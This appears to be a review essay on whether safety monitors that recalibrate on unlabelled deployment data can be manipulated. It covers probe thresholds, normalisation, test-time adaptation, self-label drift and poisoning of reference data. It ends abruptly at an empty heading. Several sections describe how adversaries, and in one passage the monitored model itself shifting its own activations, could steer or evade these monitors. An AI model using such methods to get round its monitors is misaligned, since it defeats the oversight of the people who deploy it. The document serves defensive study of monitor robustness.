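# Can a model or an adversary manipulate oversight tools that recalibrate themselves on deployment data?

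## How a monitor recalibrates itself on unlabelled data

A safety monitor scores the inputs, outputs or internal states of an AI model (the monitored model) and flags those that look unsafe. Organisations that deploy language models (deployers) run monitors alongside them to catch, for example, requests for help with a weapon. Monitors go out of date when the deployer switches to a newer model or users start asking for different things, because the scores no longer mean what they did. One remedy is to readjust the monitor on data from deployment, which have no labels showing which inputs were harmful. But anyone who can influence those data may also be able to influence the monitor. Some researchers think monitors have to adapt anyway, because fixed ones fail. Others think adaptation gives an adversary a way to manipulate the monitor, and others think the published attacks assume more access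 than a real adversary would have.

Many recent monitors read activations, the numbers a neural network computes internally while it processes an input. A probe is a small classifier, often linear, that turns activations into a score. According to Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, probes are appealing because they cost less than a second guard model, add little delay, and read the model's internal state as well as its text. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) cites work by Kramár and colleagues that informed the misuse probes in user-facing versions of Google's Gemini. A related tool, the explainer, describes what a model computed or which features drove its output. An explainer fitted to one version of a model has the same problem as a probe when the activations change.

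### A linear probe and its threshold

Take a linear probe as the running example. For an input $x$, the monitored model produces a list of activations $h(x)$ at some layer. The probe standardises each one, subtracting a stored mean and dividing by a stored spread (the standard deviation), and then takes a weighted sum:

$$z_j(x) = \frac{h_j(x)-\mu_j}{\sigma_j}, \qquad s(x) = w\cdot z(x) + b.$$

The weights $w$ and the offset $b$ are learned from labelled prompts, half harmful and half harmless in Shire and Kim's experiments. The deployer then picks a threshold $T$, and the monitor flags any input that scores $T$ or higher. Shire and Kim set $T$ to the lowest score at which the probe flags at most 1% of a separate set of harmless prompts. With 1,000 such prompts, $T$ is near the tenth-highest score.

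The false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that the monitor flags, and the true-positive rate is the share of harmful inputs that it flags. Both depend on $T$. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random harmful input scores above a random harmless one, so it does not depend on $T$.

A model update can change which prompts the probe flags without changing its AUROC. Suppose four harmless prompts score −2, −1, 0 and 1, three harmful ones score 0.5, 2 and 3, and the probe flags any score of at least $T = 2$. It flags two of the three harmful prompts and none of the harmless ones. The harmful prompt scores higher in eleven of the twelve possible harmful–harmless pairs (the exception is 0.5 and 1), so AUROC is 11/12, or about 0.92. Now suppose a model update adds 1.5 to every score. AUROC stays the same because the order does, but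 one of the four harmless prompts now scores 2.5 and the probe flags it.

The effect is just as clear at a 1% target. In a simple example, the rescaled scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and those of harmful prompts follow the same curve centred on 3. A 1% false-positive rate puts $T$ at 2.33, where the probe catches 75% of harmful prompts. If an update adds 1 to every score, the probe flags 9% of harmless prompts and 95% of harmful ones. If it subtracts 1, the probe flags 0.04% and 37%. AUROC is 0.98 in all three cases. Real updates can have the same effect. In the largest rise Shire and Kim measured, the false-positive rate went from 1.01% to 15.12% while AUROC changed by less than 0.006.

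A frozen monitor does not change after deployment. Recalibration means changing a monitor's threshold, normalisation, weights or alignment map after deployment. The deployer computes the change on a set of inputs called the reference data, which are either prompts stored in advance or prompts from live traffic.

### Moving the threshold

The simplest repair leaves the probe alone and recomputes $T$ on $n$ harmless prompts, scored through the updated model:

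$$T' = \min\Big\{t : \tfrac{1}{n}\textstyle\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[s_{\text{new}}(x_i)\ge t] \le 0.01\Big\}.$$

In the bell-curve example, where every score rose by 1, this gives $T' = 3.33$ and restores the old rates of 1% and 75%. The method needs no new labels, but someone must already have established that the stored prompts are harmless.

Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, makes the case for this kind of repair in security products. Attacks change fast and are hard to enumerate, while harmless traffic is plentiful and fairly stable, and the false-positive rate depends on harmless inputs only. Berlin refits the whole curve at each model release, so that a calibrated score of 0.3 always means a 1% false-positive rate and 0.5 always means 0.1%. The same paper gives a rule for how many harmless samples this takes. To pin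 down a false-positive rate $p$ to within a relative error $r$, with about 95% confidence, the deployer needs

$$n \approx \frac{4}{r^2 p}.$$

Setting a 1% rate to within ±25% takes 6,400 prompts. A set of 1,000 gives only about ±63%, so a nominal 1% could be anywhere from 0.4% to 1.6%. Berlin tested the method on credit-card fraud, where a 1% target came out at 1.02% on fresh data. That confirms the arithmetic but is weak evidence about probes on a language model that is being updated. For those probes, the evidence comes from Shire and Kim, whose re-set on 1,000 stored prompts brought the average rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target in all nine cases of their first phase. The re-set does not guarantee detection, because the true-positive rate at 1% still depends on the updated model.

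A deployer without a clean set of harmless prompts can carry the threshold over by rank, using unlabelled traffic. Let $F_{\text{old}}(t)$ and $F_{\text{new}}(t)$ be the shares of traffic that score below $t$ before and after the update. Then

$$T' = F_{\text{new}}^{-1}\big(F_{\text{old}}(T)\big).$$

The monitor resets its threshold so that the same share of prompts reaches it as before. If 17 prompts in 1,000 reached the old threshold, the new one is the score that 17 in 1,000 reach now. Shire and Kim call this quantile transfer. When 1% of traffic was harmful both before and after, the method kept the false-positive rate between 0.98 and 1.09 times its target.

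The rank rule becomes unreliable when the share of harmful traffic changes. If the share rises, the monitor becomes more lenient even though there is more to catch. In the bell-curve example, if the model stays the same and the harmful share rises from 1% to 5%, the rule moves $T$ from 2.33 to about 3.41, and the probe catches 34% of harmful prompts instead of 75%. Shire and Kim found the same effect on real probes. On the seven model pairs they tested with one safety dataset, the true-positive rate under quantile transfer was 21% to 23% when 5% of prompts in the later window were harmful, and 4% to 5% when 25% were.

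### Re-estimating the normalisation

Another option is to keep $w$, $b$ and $T$ and to replace the stored means and spreads with new ones, so that $z'_j(x) = (h_j(x)-\mu'_j)/\sigma'_j$. The idea comes from image recognition, where many networks contain batch-normalisation layers that standardise each feature inside the network. Li, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Revisiting Batch Normalization For Practical Domain Adaptation*, hypothesised that a network's weights hold what it has learned about the labels, while its normalisation statistics hold what is peculiar to one source of images. To move a network to a new source, they recompute the mean $\mu^t_j$ and spread $\sigma^t_j$ of each feature on unlabelled images from that source and change nothing else:

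$$y_j = \gamma_j\,\frac{x_j-\mu^t_j}{\sigma^t_j} + \beta_j,$$

where $\gamma_j$ and $\beta_j$ are a scale and a shift fixed in training.

Small batches give noisy statistics, so Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, blend old and new:

$$\bar\mu = \frac{N}{N+n}\,\mu_{\text{old}} + \frac{n}{N+n}\,\mu_{\text{new}},$$

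with the same blend for the variance. Here $n$ is the number of new inputs, and $N$ is a "pseudo sample size", the number of inputs for which the old statistics count. With $N = n$ the result lies halfway between them. A very large $N$ ignores the new data and $N = 0$ ignores the old. On blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted photographs, full re-estimation cut the benchmark error score of a standard network from 76.7 to 62.2, which is a large gain for so little computation.

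However, a few extreme inputs can easily shift a mean. If $m$ of the $n$ inputs in a batch lie a distance $L$ above the average of the rest, they move the batch mean by $mL/n$. The formula doesn't limit $L$, and *MedBN* (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) proves that a single input can in principle move the mean arbitrarily far.

Recalibrating a probe has a second problem, which arises even without an adversary: the stored statistics come from training prompts that were half harmful, while live traffic is almost all harmless. Suppose the probe in the bell-curve example reads a single activation equal to the rescaled score. On the training prompts, the activation has a mean of 1.5 and a spread of 1.8. On traffic with 1% harmful prompts, the mean is 0.03 and the spread is 1.04. Switching to the traffic statistics shifts harmless prompts up to the old middle of the mixed training set and stretches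 the scale, so the probe flags about 31% of harmless prompts. Shire and Kim found that restandardising on traffic with 1% harmful prompts left false-positive rates at roughly 5 to 24 times the target, which was worse than no repair in eight of nine cases. With a reference set as balanced as the training data, the rates were 1.0 to 1.7 times the target.

### Changing the weights

Test-time adaptation means updating a trained model on the unlabelled inputs it meets in use. It can go beyond the normalisation statistics and change the model's learned parameters. The best-known method is the one that Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, introduced. Tent minimises the entropy of the model's predictions, a measure of how undecided they are:

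$$H(\hat y) = -\sum_c p(\hat y_c)\log p(\hat y_c),$$

where $p(\hat y_c)$ is the probability the model assigns to class $c$. For each batch, Tent throws away the stored normalisation statistics, estimates new ones, and makes its predictions. It then takes one gradient step on the scales $\gamma$ and shifts $\beta$ in the direction that lowers the average entropy, a change that takes effect from the next batch. These parameters make up less than 1% of the network. Adapting on a single prediction would be pointless, since assigning all the probability to the likeliest class brings the entropy to zero. Sharing the parameters across a batch rules out that shortcut.

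The same objective applied to a probe shows what kind of information goes into the update. For a probe trained by logistic regression, the score before any rescaling gives the probability of harm as $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$. Differentiating the entropy gives $\partial H/\partial s = -s\,p(1-p)$, so a gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the weights by

$$w \leftarrow w + \eta\, s\,p(1-p)\,z(x).$$

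On any one input, the update raises a positive score and lowers a negative one. This strengthens the probe's existing classification, whether or not it is correct.

Self-labels work in a similar way. A classifier's own predictions, used as if they were true labels when it is retrained, are its self-labels (the literature mostly says pseudo-labels). In the two-class case, the deployer picks a confidence level $c$, sets $\hat y_i = 1$ where $p(x_i)\ge c$ and $\hat y_i = 0$ where $p(x_i)\le 1-c$, drops the inputs in between, and minimises the ordinary training loss

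$$-\sum_i \big[\hat y_i\log p(x_i) + (1-\hat y_i)\log(1-p(x_i))\big].$$

Both methods can work well when the model starts out mostly right. On heavily corrupted small images, Wang and colleagues report an error of 40.8% without adaptation, 15.7% with self-labels and 14.3% with Tent. But the methods can make a model worse if it starts out mostly wrong. On a hard transfer from handwritten digits to photographed house numbers, Tent raised the error from 71.3% to 79.8%. The survey *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024) warns that entropy minimisation can let errors accumulate during adaptation. Later methods are designed to limit this by selecting the data they use. EATA, described in *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023), updates only on inputs whose entropy is already low. All of these experiments concern image classifiers, and the probe repairs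 recommended by Duan and by Shire and Kim don't require changing the weights, so any prediction about how weight updates would affect a safety probe is partly an extrapolation.

### Mapping new activations back to old ones

When the model has changed but the deployer still has the old version, there is a more direct route. The deployer runs the same unlabelled prompts through both models and fits a map $A$ from the new activations $\phi_{\text{new}}$ to the old ones $\phi_{\text{old}}$. The original probe $h$ then reads the mapped activations, $h(A\,\phi_{\text{new}}(x))$. Duan proposed this for probes without saying how to fit $A$. Shire and Kim tried two standard ways. Leaving out the centring terms, ridge regression solves

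$$\min_A \sum_i \lVert A\,\phi_{\text{new}}(x_i) - \phi_{\text{old}}(x_i)\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert A\rVert^2,$$

where $\lambda$ keeps the entries of $A$ small, and the Procrustes method drops the penalty but allows $A$ only to rotate or reflect.

The map can help only if the new activations still contain the information the probe needs. Duan's results suggest that they usually do. Probes retrained with labels on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC, so the updates had moved the signal rather than erased it. The label-free map repaired all 111 degraded probes in Duan's test grid, where repair meant recovering half the lost AUROC or exceeding 0.70. But AUROC measures only ranking, so, as in the bell-curve example, it can't show whether the threshold still gives the intended false-positive rate. In Shire and Kim's experiments, the false-positive rate was off target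 by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases with the ridge map and in 13 of 27 with the Procrustes map, so a deployer who realigns still has to check the threshold.

### Why unlabelled data cannot settle the correction

Each of these methods corrects the monitor based on a change in unlabelled data, but the right correction depends on what caused the change. In the bell-curve example, traffic with 1% harmful prompts has a mean score of 0.03. If the mean is 0.33 a week later, there are at least four possible explanations.

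| Cause | What happened | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Changed model | An update added 0.3 to every score | Raise $T$ by 0.3 |
| Changed users | Harmless prompts now score 0.3 higher, harmful ones do not | Raise $T$ only if holding false alarms at 1% is worth some lost detection |
| More harmful traffic | The harmful share rose from 1% to 11% | Leave $T$ alone |
| Manipulation | Someone supplied a tenth of the traffic, chosen to score around 3 | Discard those prompts and leave $T$ alone |

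Raising $T$ by 0.3 when nothing but the traffic mix has changed cuts detection from 75% to 65%.

Looking at the whole distribution of scores helps a little, because a cluster of extra high scores looks different from a general rise. But it can't distinguish between the last two rows, or in general between harmful prompts and unusual but harmless ones. For example, two deployments could have identical score distributions even though the top 5% of prompts are requests for help with poisons in one and chemistry homework in the other. Any rule that uses only the scores would set the same threshold for both, and that threshold would be wrong for at least one. Shire and Kim cite an anonymous 2026 submission with a similar formal result for probes that predict a vision-language model's errors. The result is that no map computed from unlabelled scores alone can be calibrated for every update.

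Recalibration without labels therefore always rests on an assumption about what changed. Schneider and colleagues assume that a given input keeps its label and that the shift affects only the means and spreads of the activations. Both assumptions are reasonable for photographs, because fog alters all the images in a similar way without changing what they show. A rise in harmful traffic breaks the second assumption because it adds prompts at one end of the scale. Subtracting the new mean then removes part of the difference that the probe is meant to detect.

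Stored reference data remove some of the ambiguity about why a monitor's scores have shifted. If the deployer scores the same harmless prompts before and after an update, new users and a new traffic mix cannot affect the result, so any shift must come from the model, unless someone has tampered with the store. However, the stored prompts do not show how users have changed, and live traffic mixes all the causes together. Neither source shows whether the monitor still catches harmful inputs, so the deployer also needs a canary set of secret, labelled harmful examples held back to test this.

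### Who can influence the data

Poisoning means placing chosen inputs in the data a system learns from in order to change its later behaviour. Induced drift is a gradual change in the data that someone causes on purpose so that the tool adjusts to it. Four parties could attempt either, and they differ in what they can access.

An outside user can only send prompts, so they can influence recalibration only if the monitor recalibrates on live traffic. *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes what such a user could realistically know and do. They may know the model's architecture and starting weights, but not the current weights, which keep changing on the deployer's servers. They can see only their own queries. They have to act while adaptation is running, every query counts toward a limit, and their inputs share each batch with those of ordinary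 users.

Someone who can write to the stored reference data, such as an insider or a supplier of the dataset, is in a stronger position. They control a share of a small, fixed set of perhaps 1,000 prompts, and they can choose their changes well because these prompts often come from public datasets that anyone can read. They can therefore influence a threshold that is re-set on stored prompts, which an outside user can't do.

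The producer of a model update, such as the lab that trains the model or a contractor who fine-tunes it, controls the new model's weights and therefore every activation the probe takes as input. Shire and Kim consider producers who shift the scores of all prompts and producers who shift only the scores of prompts in one category of harm. The second kind of producer barely changes the scores of harmless prompts, which a label-free repair relies on. Shire and Kim assume that these attackers have the access they need, and do not show that anyone does.

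Shire and Kim do not list the monitored model itself among their attackers. It would not need to break into a data store, because the probe and most of these repairs use its activations as input. If it could shift those activations deliberately, it could affect a recalibration on stored prompts as well as one on live traffic. Shire and Kim do cite work in which researchers fine-tuned a model to edit its own activations along the direction a monitor reads. A model that did this without being trained to would also have to identify which of its inputs the deployer was using as reference data.

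## Why fixed monitors go out of date, and the case for adaptation

The case for recalibrating a monitor is that frozen monitors often stop working. Deployers fine-tune and replace their models, attackers change what they write, and researchers have found that both kinds of change can break monitors that worked well at launch. If a frozen monitor kept working, a deployer would avoid recalibration, because it gives several parties a way to influence the monitor.

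### What model updates do to a frozen probe

Duan trained linear probes on two open models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, froze the probes, and tested them on updated versions of the same models. The four tasks were detecting harmful requests, detecting high-stakes situations, detecting personal information, and telling unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them. Across both models and all four tasks, twelve updates, six layers and five training samples per probe gave 2,880 combinations. Duan completed only 2,520 of them because some compressed versions of Gemma were not publicly available.

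Five of the updates were forms of quantisation, which stores a model's numbers at lower precision to make it cheaper to run. The other seven were fine-tunes with adapters, small sets of extra weights trained on top of the original ones. The adapters taught general instruction following, safe behaviour or the removal of personal information. AUROC fell by 0.05 or more, which Duan called a big drop, in 43% of combinations with ordinary adapters, 54% with adapters trained on a quantised model, and only 1% to 3% with quantisation alone. After fine-tuning, about one combination in seven had an AUROC below 0.70, which Duan treats as unusable. None of the 840 quantisation combinations fell that far. Duan's explanation is that quantisation methods are designed to preserve the model's behaviour and mostly preserve its activations too, while fine-tuning can rearrange them.

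The damage also depended on the task. Across all twelve updates, there was a big drop in 57% of combinations for personal information, 36% for harmful requests, and 8% for telling unsafe requests from safe lookalikes. Some of the difference may come from the choice of updates, since two of the seven fine-tunes retrained how the model handles personal information.

The study's repair results are its most encouraging evidence for adaptation. In a separate grid of 216 combinations, the label-free map repaired all 111 that needed it. Duan set a low bar for a repair, but the typical result was well above it. The AUROC of the personal-information probes started at about 0.855, fell by 0.13 to 0.15, and recovered to between 0.853 and 0.861. When Duan shuffled the pairs of old and new activations before fitting the map, the probes did much worse, so the original map had captured a real correspondence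 between the two models.

Both models are small by current standards, and the high-stakes task uses synthetic templates, so the exact percentages probably won't carry over to other deployments. The basic pattern seems more robust, because it held in both models and at every cutoff Duan tried for what counts as a big drop. But it supports a fairly limited kind of adaptation, since the deployer needs to fit the map only when the model changes and can do so without live traffic.

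### Updates that leave the ranking intact

A threshold can fail even when the ranking of prompts barely changes, so AUROC understates the problem. Shire and Kim set a probe's threshold for a 1% false-positive rate, then froze both the probe and the threshold across 16 updates between publicly released models. They tested two of the updates on a second dataset as well, for a total of 18 cases. The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten cases and fell by more than half in one. Duan's AUROC criteria would have flagged none of the 18.

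The largest rise, from 1.01% to 15.12%, came from replacing the base version of Mistral-7B with its instruction-tuned version. For a service with a million harmless prompts a day, this would mean about 151,000 false alarms instead of 10,000.

The one case in the other direction is more worrying for safety. When Mistral-7B-Instruct was updated from version 0.1 to version 0.2, the probe's false-positive rate fell to about a twentieth of its earlier value, and the share of harmful prompts it caught fell from 0.738 to 0.365. AUROC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973. A deployer who looked only at the number of alarms could easily have mistaken the drop for an improvement.

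In all ten cases where false alarms rose, detection rose as well, so a frozen threshold lost much of its detection in only one of the 18 cases. The other failures mainly added false alarms, although operators are unlikely to keep running a monitor that flags 15% of harmless traffic. Most of the large shifts came from replacing a base model with an instruction-tuned one, which few deployers would do while a monitor was in use. The four cases closest to a routine upgrade replaced one release of an instruction-tuned model with the next, and the false-positive rate changed by a factor of two or more in two of them. In one of those two, the default system text also changed, so the new weights may not be the only cause. Shire and Kim warn against comparing their two groups of updates directly, because the groups differ in prompt format as well as in the kind of update.

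Fine-tuning a model for safety may be especially disruptive to fixed monitors. Shire and Kim fine-tuned one model on different datasets for 25 steps each and measured the false-positive rate at the worst layer in each case. The rate was 1.6 times its target after training on general instructions and 21 times its target after training on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset for training safer responses. The result comes from one model and one training recipe, but the effect is plausible because safety training changes how a model processes the prompts that a safety probe has to classify.

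Resetting the threshold corrected the false-positive rate in Shire and Kim's tests. Like Duan's map, it has the advantage that the deployer can do it once per update, without live traffic.

### Attacks that change over time

Stored prompts don't help when the attacks themselves change. The best evidence concerns jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training. For *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month of data, using human-checked labels, and did not update it. It missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. The detector is a fine-tuned language model that monitors the text of prompts, rather than an activation probe.

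Piet and colleagues then let the detector retrain itself each week. The current detector labelled that week's prompts, the researchers added these labels to the training set, and a new detector trained on everything collected so far took over the following week. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, this cut the share of jailbreaks missed from about 4% to 0.3%. Retraining each week on correct labels for every prompt did no better. They attribute the success to jailbreaks changing slowly enough that each week's detector could still label the next week's prompts almost perfectly.

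This is the strongest result in favour of adapting on live data, but Piet and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't know about the detector, or at least doesn't design jailbreaks to get past it. They also leave out multi-turn and computer-optimised attacks. Their experiment therefore shows that a detector trained on self-labels can keep up with ordinary drift, but not what happens when someone sends prompts in order to change the next detector.

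The data probably make self-training look easier than it would be in practice, for two reasons. First, about 3,000 of the jailbreaks combine 76 templates with different harmful requests, sampled according to each template's popularity on a jailbreak-sharing website. Once a detector has learned a popular template, the same template keeps appearing for months. Second, about one in six prompts in the dataset is a jailbreak, while Piet and colleagues acknowledge that harmless prompts far outnumber jailbreaks on a real service. If only one prompt in a thousand were a jailbreak, a detector with a 0.1% false-positive rate would flag roughly as many harmless prompts as jailbreaks, and about half of its "jailbreak" self-labels would be wrong.

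Self-training also did little for attacks of a new type. When Piet and colleagues tried two automated attack methods that were not in the dataset, the self-trained detector caught only 10% and 14% of the prompts that had succeeded in producing harmful output. Another method, which they call active monitoring, caught 51% and 79%. It extracts the suspected jailbreak from a prompt, combines it with ten known harmful questions, and checks whether a model answers them. Active monitoring involves no training, and its accuracy stayed constant over the ten months. On the main dataset it caught 95.9% of successful jailbreaks at a 1% false-positive rate. So a monitor doesn't have to adapt if it tests for something that stays the same as attacks change. However, active monitoring is less accurate than the self-trained detector on familiar attacks, and it needs several extra model calls for each suspicious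 prompt.

### Adaptive guardrails in practice

Sangfor Technologies, a Chinese security company, has used an adaptive guardrail (its term for a monitor that screens a model's inputs and outputs) in a commercial product since April 2026. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the guardrail, a small language model with 1.7 billion parameters, works. An update starts when Sangfor's security staff confirm that the guardrail is missing a new jailbreak technique or a new category of harm, which they learn about from customers, internal testing and published research. The system also looks for unfamiliar topics in live traffic by measuring how far each conversation is from its nearest neighbours in the training data. Once a cluster of unusual conversations has at least 30 members, the system passes it to the staff.

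After a person has confirmed the problem, the staff write a description of it and supply at least 30 examples. The rest is normally automatic:

- Language models generate about 4,000 harmful and harmless training examples.
- Another stage checks the labels and keeps mainly the examples that the current guardrail gets wrong or is unsure about.
- The system trains a new guardrail from the original base model, on the data kept from this round and all earlier ones.
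- The new version goes into service if it scores at least 95 out of 100 on the new threat and loses no more than five points on any earlier one. The score is F1, which penalises both missed harm and false alarms.

A round takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work. The manual process took 40 to 90 hours per threat, and the team could handle at most three or four threats a month. Between April and June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. The exception was an attack in a language with little training data, which went to the staff after two failed attempts. People step in to confirm that there is a problem and to take over when the system can't solve it.

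The improvements were large. On prompts asking for help with gambling, the original guardrail caught 43% of harmful prompts and flagged 18% of harmless ones. After the update for that threat, it caught 99% of harmful prompts and flagged 1.5% of harmless ones. The final version was also about as accurate as the original on six general safety benchmarks, which suggests that learning new threats did not much reduce its accuracy elsewhere.

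Ming and colleagues keep the human confirmation step because they think it makes the system hard to poison. Their experiments measure speed and accuracy and do not test that belief, but they do provide evidence that a fully automatic trigger can fail without being poisoned. A competing system, AdaptiveGuard, adapts only when a prompt looks unusual. It never adapted to two new categories of misinformation because the prompts looked like normal traffic.

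A guardrail can also adapt without retraining. *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) leaves the guardrail model unchanged and gives it a growing memory of written policies. When users report mistakes, a larger model turns the reports into general rules about what to allow or refuse. If similar cases have received different labels, the system also writes narrower rules for those cases. The guardrail consults the relevant rules before each decision.

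Some reports will be wrong, so LiSA uses a general rule only after enough evidence has accumulated. Suppose that $s$ reports support a rule and $c$ contradict it. LiSA treats the rule's unknown accuracy as following a Beta distribution, and uses the rule only if

$$Q_{0.05}\big(\mathrm{Beta}(1+s,\,1+c)\big) \ge 0.55,$$

where $Q_{0.05}$ is the value that the accuracy exceeds with 95% probability. When no report contradicts the rule, the left-hand side is $0.05^{1/(1+s)}$. This is 0.549 for four supporting reports and 0.607 for five, so the rule comes into use at the fifth report.

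Kim and colleagues tested LiSA in simulated deployments lasting five to ten days, with cases about privacy and harmful actions by AI agents. The fixed guardrail had an average F1 score of 0.818 on a scale from 0 to 1, and LiSA raised it to 0.962. The score fell to 0.933 when the researchers flipped 10% of the reported labels at random, and to 0.917 when they flipped 20%. Most of this robustness came from the evidence requirement, since without it the score with 20% flipped was 0.854.

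So LiSA copes well with careless users, whose random errors tend to contradict one another, but dishonest users could coordinate false reports that agree. Five consistent reports satisfy the formula whether or not they are true, and the narrower rules have no evidence requirement. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that errors in real reports may be correlated or systematic, which their simulation does not cover.

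### Errors that reinforce themselves

The first objection to adaptation is that a monitor learning from its own output also learns its own mistakes. Each round of mistakes can make the next round worse, even without an adversary.

Bad labels can build up quickly when a probe is retrained on its own labels. Suppose the bell-curve probe from the previous section screens 10,000 prompts, of which 100 are harmful. At a 1% false-positive rate, it flags 75 of the harmful prompts and 99 of the harmless ones. If the deployer retrains the probe on these labels, more than half of the "harmful" examples are actually harmless, and the 25 harmful prompts that it missed become examples of harmless text. The retrained probe then labels the next batch. Keeping only high-confidence labels reduces the number of errors but doesn't remove the high-confidence ones.

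Malware researchers faced this problem years ago. *DroidEvolver* introduced a detector for malicious Android apps that updates itself using its own predictions, with no human labels after the initial training. Its evaluation used about 68,000 apps, roughly half of them malicious. Kan, Pendlebury and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Labelless Drift Adaptation for Malware Detection*, removed sources of bias from that evaluation and found that performance deteriorated quickly as the model "poisons itself". They built a more robust version and concluded that self-labels are still promising when true labels are scarce, provided that designers take great care to prevent feedback loops. *ADAPT* (2025) points out that predictions become less reliable as the data shift, which is when a self-updating detector depends on them most. Li and Bertino (2025), in *LFreeDA*, still describe fully label-free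 adaptation for malware detectors as largely unexplored.

The most systematic evidence comes from image classification. In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) suspected that earlier tests of test-time adaptation were too short to reveal long-run failures. They built a stream of 7.5 million images, ten times as long as the usual benchmark, in which one kind of corruption gradually turns into another. On this stream, most of the leading methods ended up less accurate than a model that never adapted. The table compares the usual benchmark with the medium-difficulty version of the long stream.

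| Method | What changes during use | Accuracy, usual benchmark | Accuracy, long stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | Nothing | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Normalisation only | Means and spreads, computed afresh for each batch | 31.5% | 27.9% |
| Tent | Normalisation, plus learned scales and shifts | 15.6% | 1.4% |
| ETA | As Tent, but only on selected inputs | 43.8% | 1.1% |
| EATA | As ETA, with a penalty for moving far from the original weights | 41.8% | 35.4% |

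ETA was the best of these methods on the usual benchmark but the worst on the long stream, so a developer who had run only the shorter test would have had no warning. EATA held up on the long stream, but with a different type of network it also fell below the model that never adapted (38.5% against 42.0%). Normalisation on its own improved accuracy in both tests, probably because it starts again with every batch, so an error in one batch does not affect the next.

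Many methods try to stabilise self-training by using two copies of the model, a student that adapts and a teacher that provides its training targets. The teacher's weights are a slow moving average of the student's. Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, show that this only delays the problem. After $n$ updates, the teacher's weights are

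$$\theta^{\text{teacher}}_n = \beta^n\theta_0 + (1-\beta)\sum_{i=1}^{n}\beta^{\,n-i}\,\theta^{\text{student}}_i,$$

where $\theta_0$ are the original weights and $\beta$ is usually 0.999. The original weights account for 37% of the teacher after 1,000 updates and for less than 1% after 5,000. From then on, the teacher is essentially an average of students that learned from earlier teachers, and any errors they picked up feed into the next set of targets.

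In one experiment, the moving-average teacher raised accuracy from 18.0% to 27.3% on the usual sequence of corrupted images. When the sequence was repeated 20 times, its average accuracy fell to 7.9%, compared with 31.3% for a teacher whose weights never changed. A teacher with a slower moving average stayed accurate for longer, but it too had fallen well behind the fixed teacher after 100 repetitions.

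It is unclear how far these results apply to safety monitors. The image classifiers choose among many categories and update after every batch, while a monitor usually makes a yes-or-no decision and might retrain once a week. But the experiments by Piet and colleagues show hints of the same weakness. The table shows the share of jailbreaks detected at a 1% false-positive rate.

| Set-up | Frozen detector | Retrained on self-labels | Retrained on true labels |
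|---|---|---|---|
| One month of initial labels, weekly retraining | 98.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| One week of initial labels, weekly retraining | 98.0% | 97.5% | 99.8% |
| One week of initial labels, retraining every two months | 98.0% | 96.3% | 99.7% |
| Small classifier on top of a frozen language model, one month of initial labels | 96.4% | 95.6% | 99.9% |

With less initial data, less frequent retraining or a smaller trainable part, self-labels did slightly worse than no retraining. The last row matters most here, because a small classifier on top of a frozen language model is the closest thing in the study to an activation probe. The evidence that self-labels do harm is weak, because the gaps are small and Piet and colleagues ran each set-up only once, apart from the main experiment. True labels did clearly better, bringing detection to at least 99.7% in each of the last three rows, so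 the classifiers could learn the new jailbreaks and the self-labels limited their performance.

Supporters of adaptation can reasonably reply that this objection applies to self-labels rather than to adaptation in general. Duan's map and the threshold re-set don't use the monitor's own predictions. Sangfor's system learns from human-confirmed examples, and LiSA learns from user corrections. The gambling threat shows the risk of self-labels. The original guardrail missed 57% of the harmful prompts, so if it had retrained on its own labels, it would have learned that most requests for help with gambling were harmless.

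## The case that adaptation makes monitors easier to manipulate

Adapting to its own labels can damage a monitor even when nobody is attacking it. Critics of adaptation see a more basic weakness when there is an adversary. A frozen classifier's verdict depends only on the input it is classifying, so an adversary can disguise their own harmful prompts but cannot change how the monitor treats anyone else's. An adaptive classifier's verdict also depends on the other inputs it has adapted to, so an adversary can change the verdict on a prompt they did not write and may never see.

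Adaptation could make attacks on a safety monitor much more rewarding. An adversary facing a frozen monitor has to disguise every harmful prompt, and a disguise that works for one may fail for the next. If the adversary can shift the monitor's threshold or weights instead, plainly worded harmful prompts may get through, including those from people who had no part in the attack. The adversary could also make the monitor flag so many ordinary prompts that it becomes unusable.

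In 2023, two research groups showed that adaptation can make image classifiers easier to manipulate. Judging how far their results apply to safety monitors requires some inference.

### How one input changes the verdict on another

The simplest route is through the batch-normalisation statistics that many adaptive image classifiers recompute on each batch. Suppose a batch contains 200 images, and that one feature has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 among ordinary images. If five images have a value of 10 on that feature, they move the batch mean by $5 \times 10/200 = 0.25$ standard deviations. They change the spread even more:

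$$\sigma^2 = \frac{195\times 1 + 5\times 100}{200} - 0.25^2 \approx 3.41, \qquad \sigma \approx 1.85.$$

An ordinary, unaltered image with a value of 2 now has a standardised value of $(2-0.25)/1.85 \approx 0.95$, so the next layer receives a number less than half as large as before. The next normalisation layer computes its statistics on these shifted features, and the changes can compound through the network. An adversary who knows the network can look for malicious images that together cause a particular wrong answer on a particular image.

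If the classifier adapts only its normalisation, the effect ends with the batch, because the next batch gets fresh statistics.

### How the error reaches later batches

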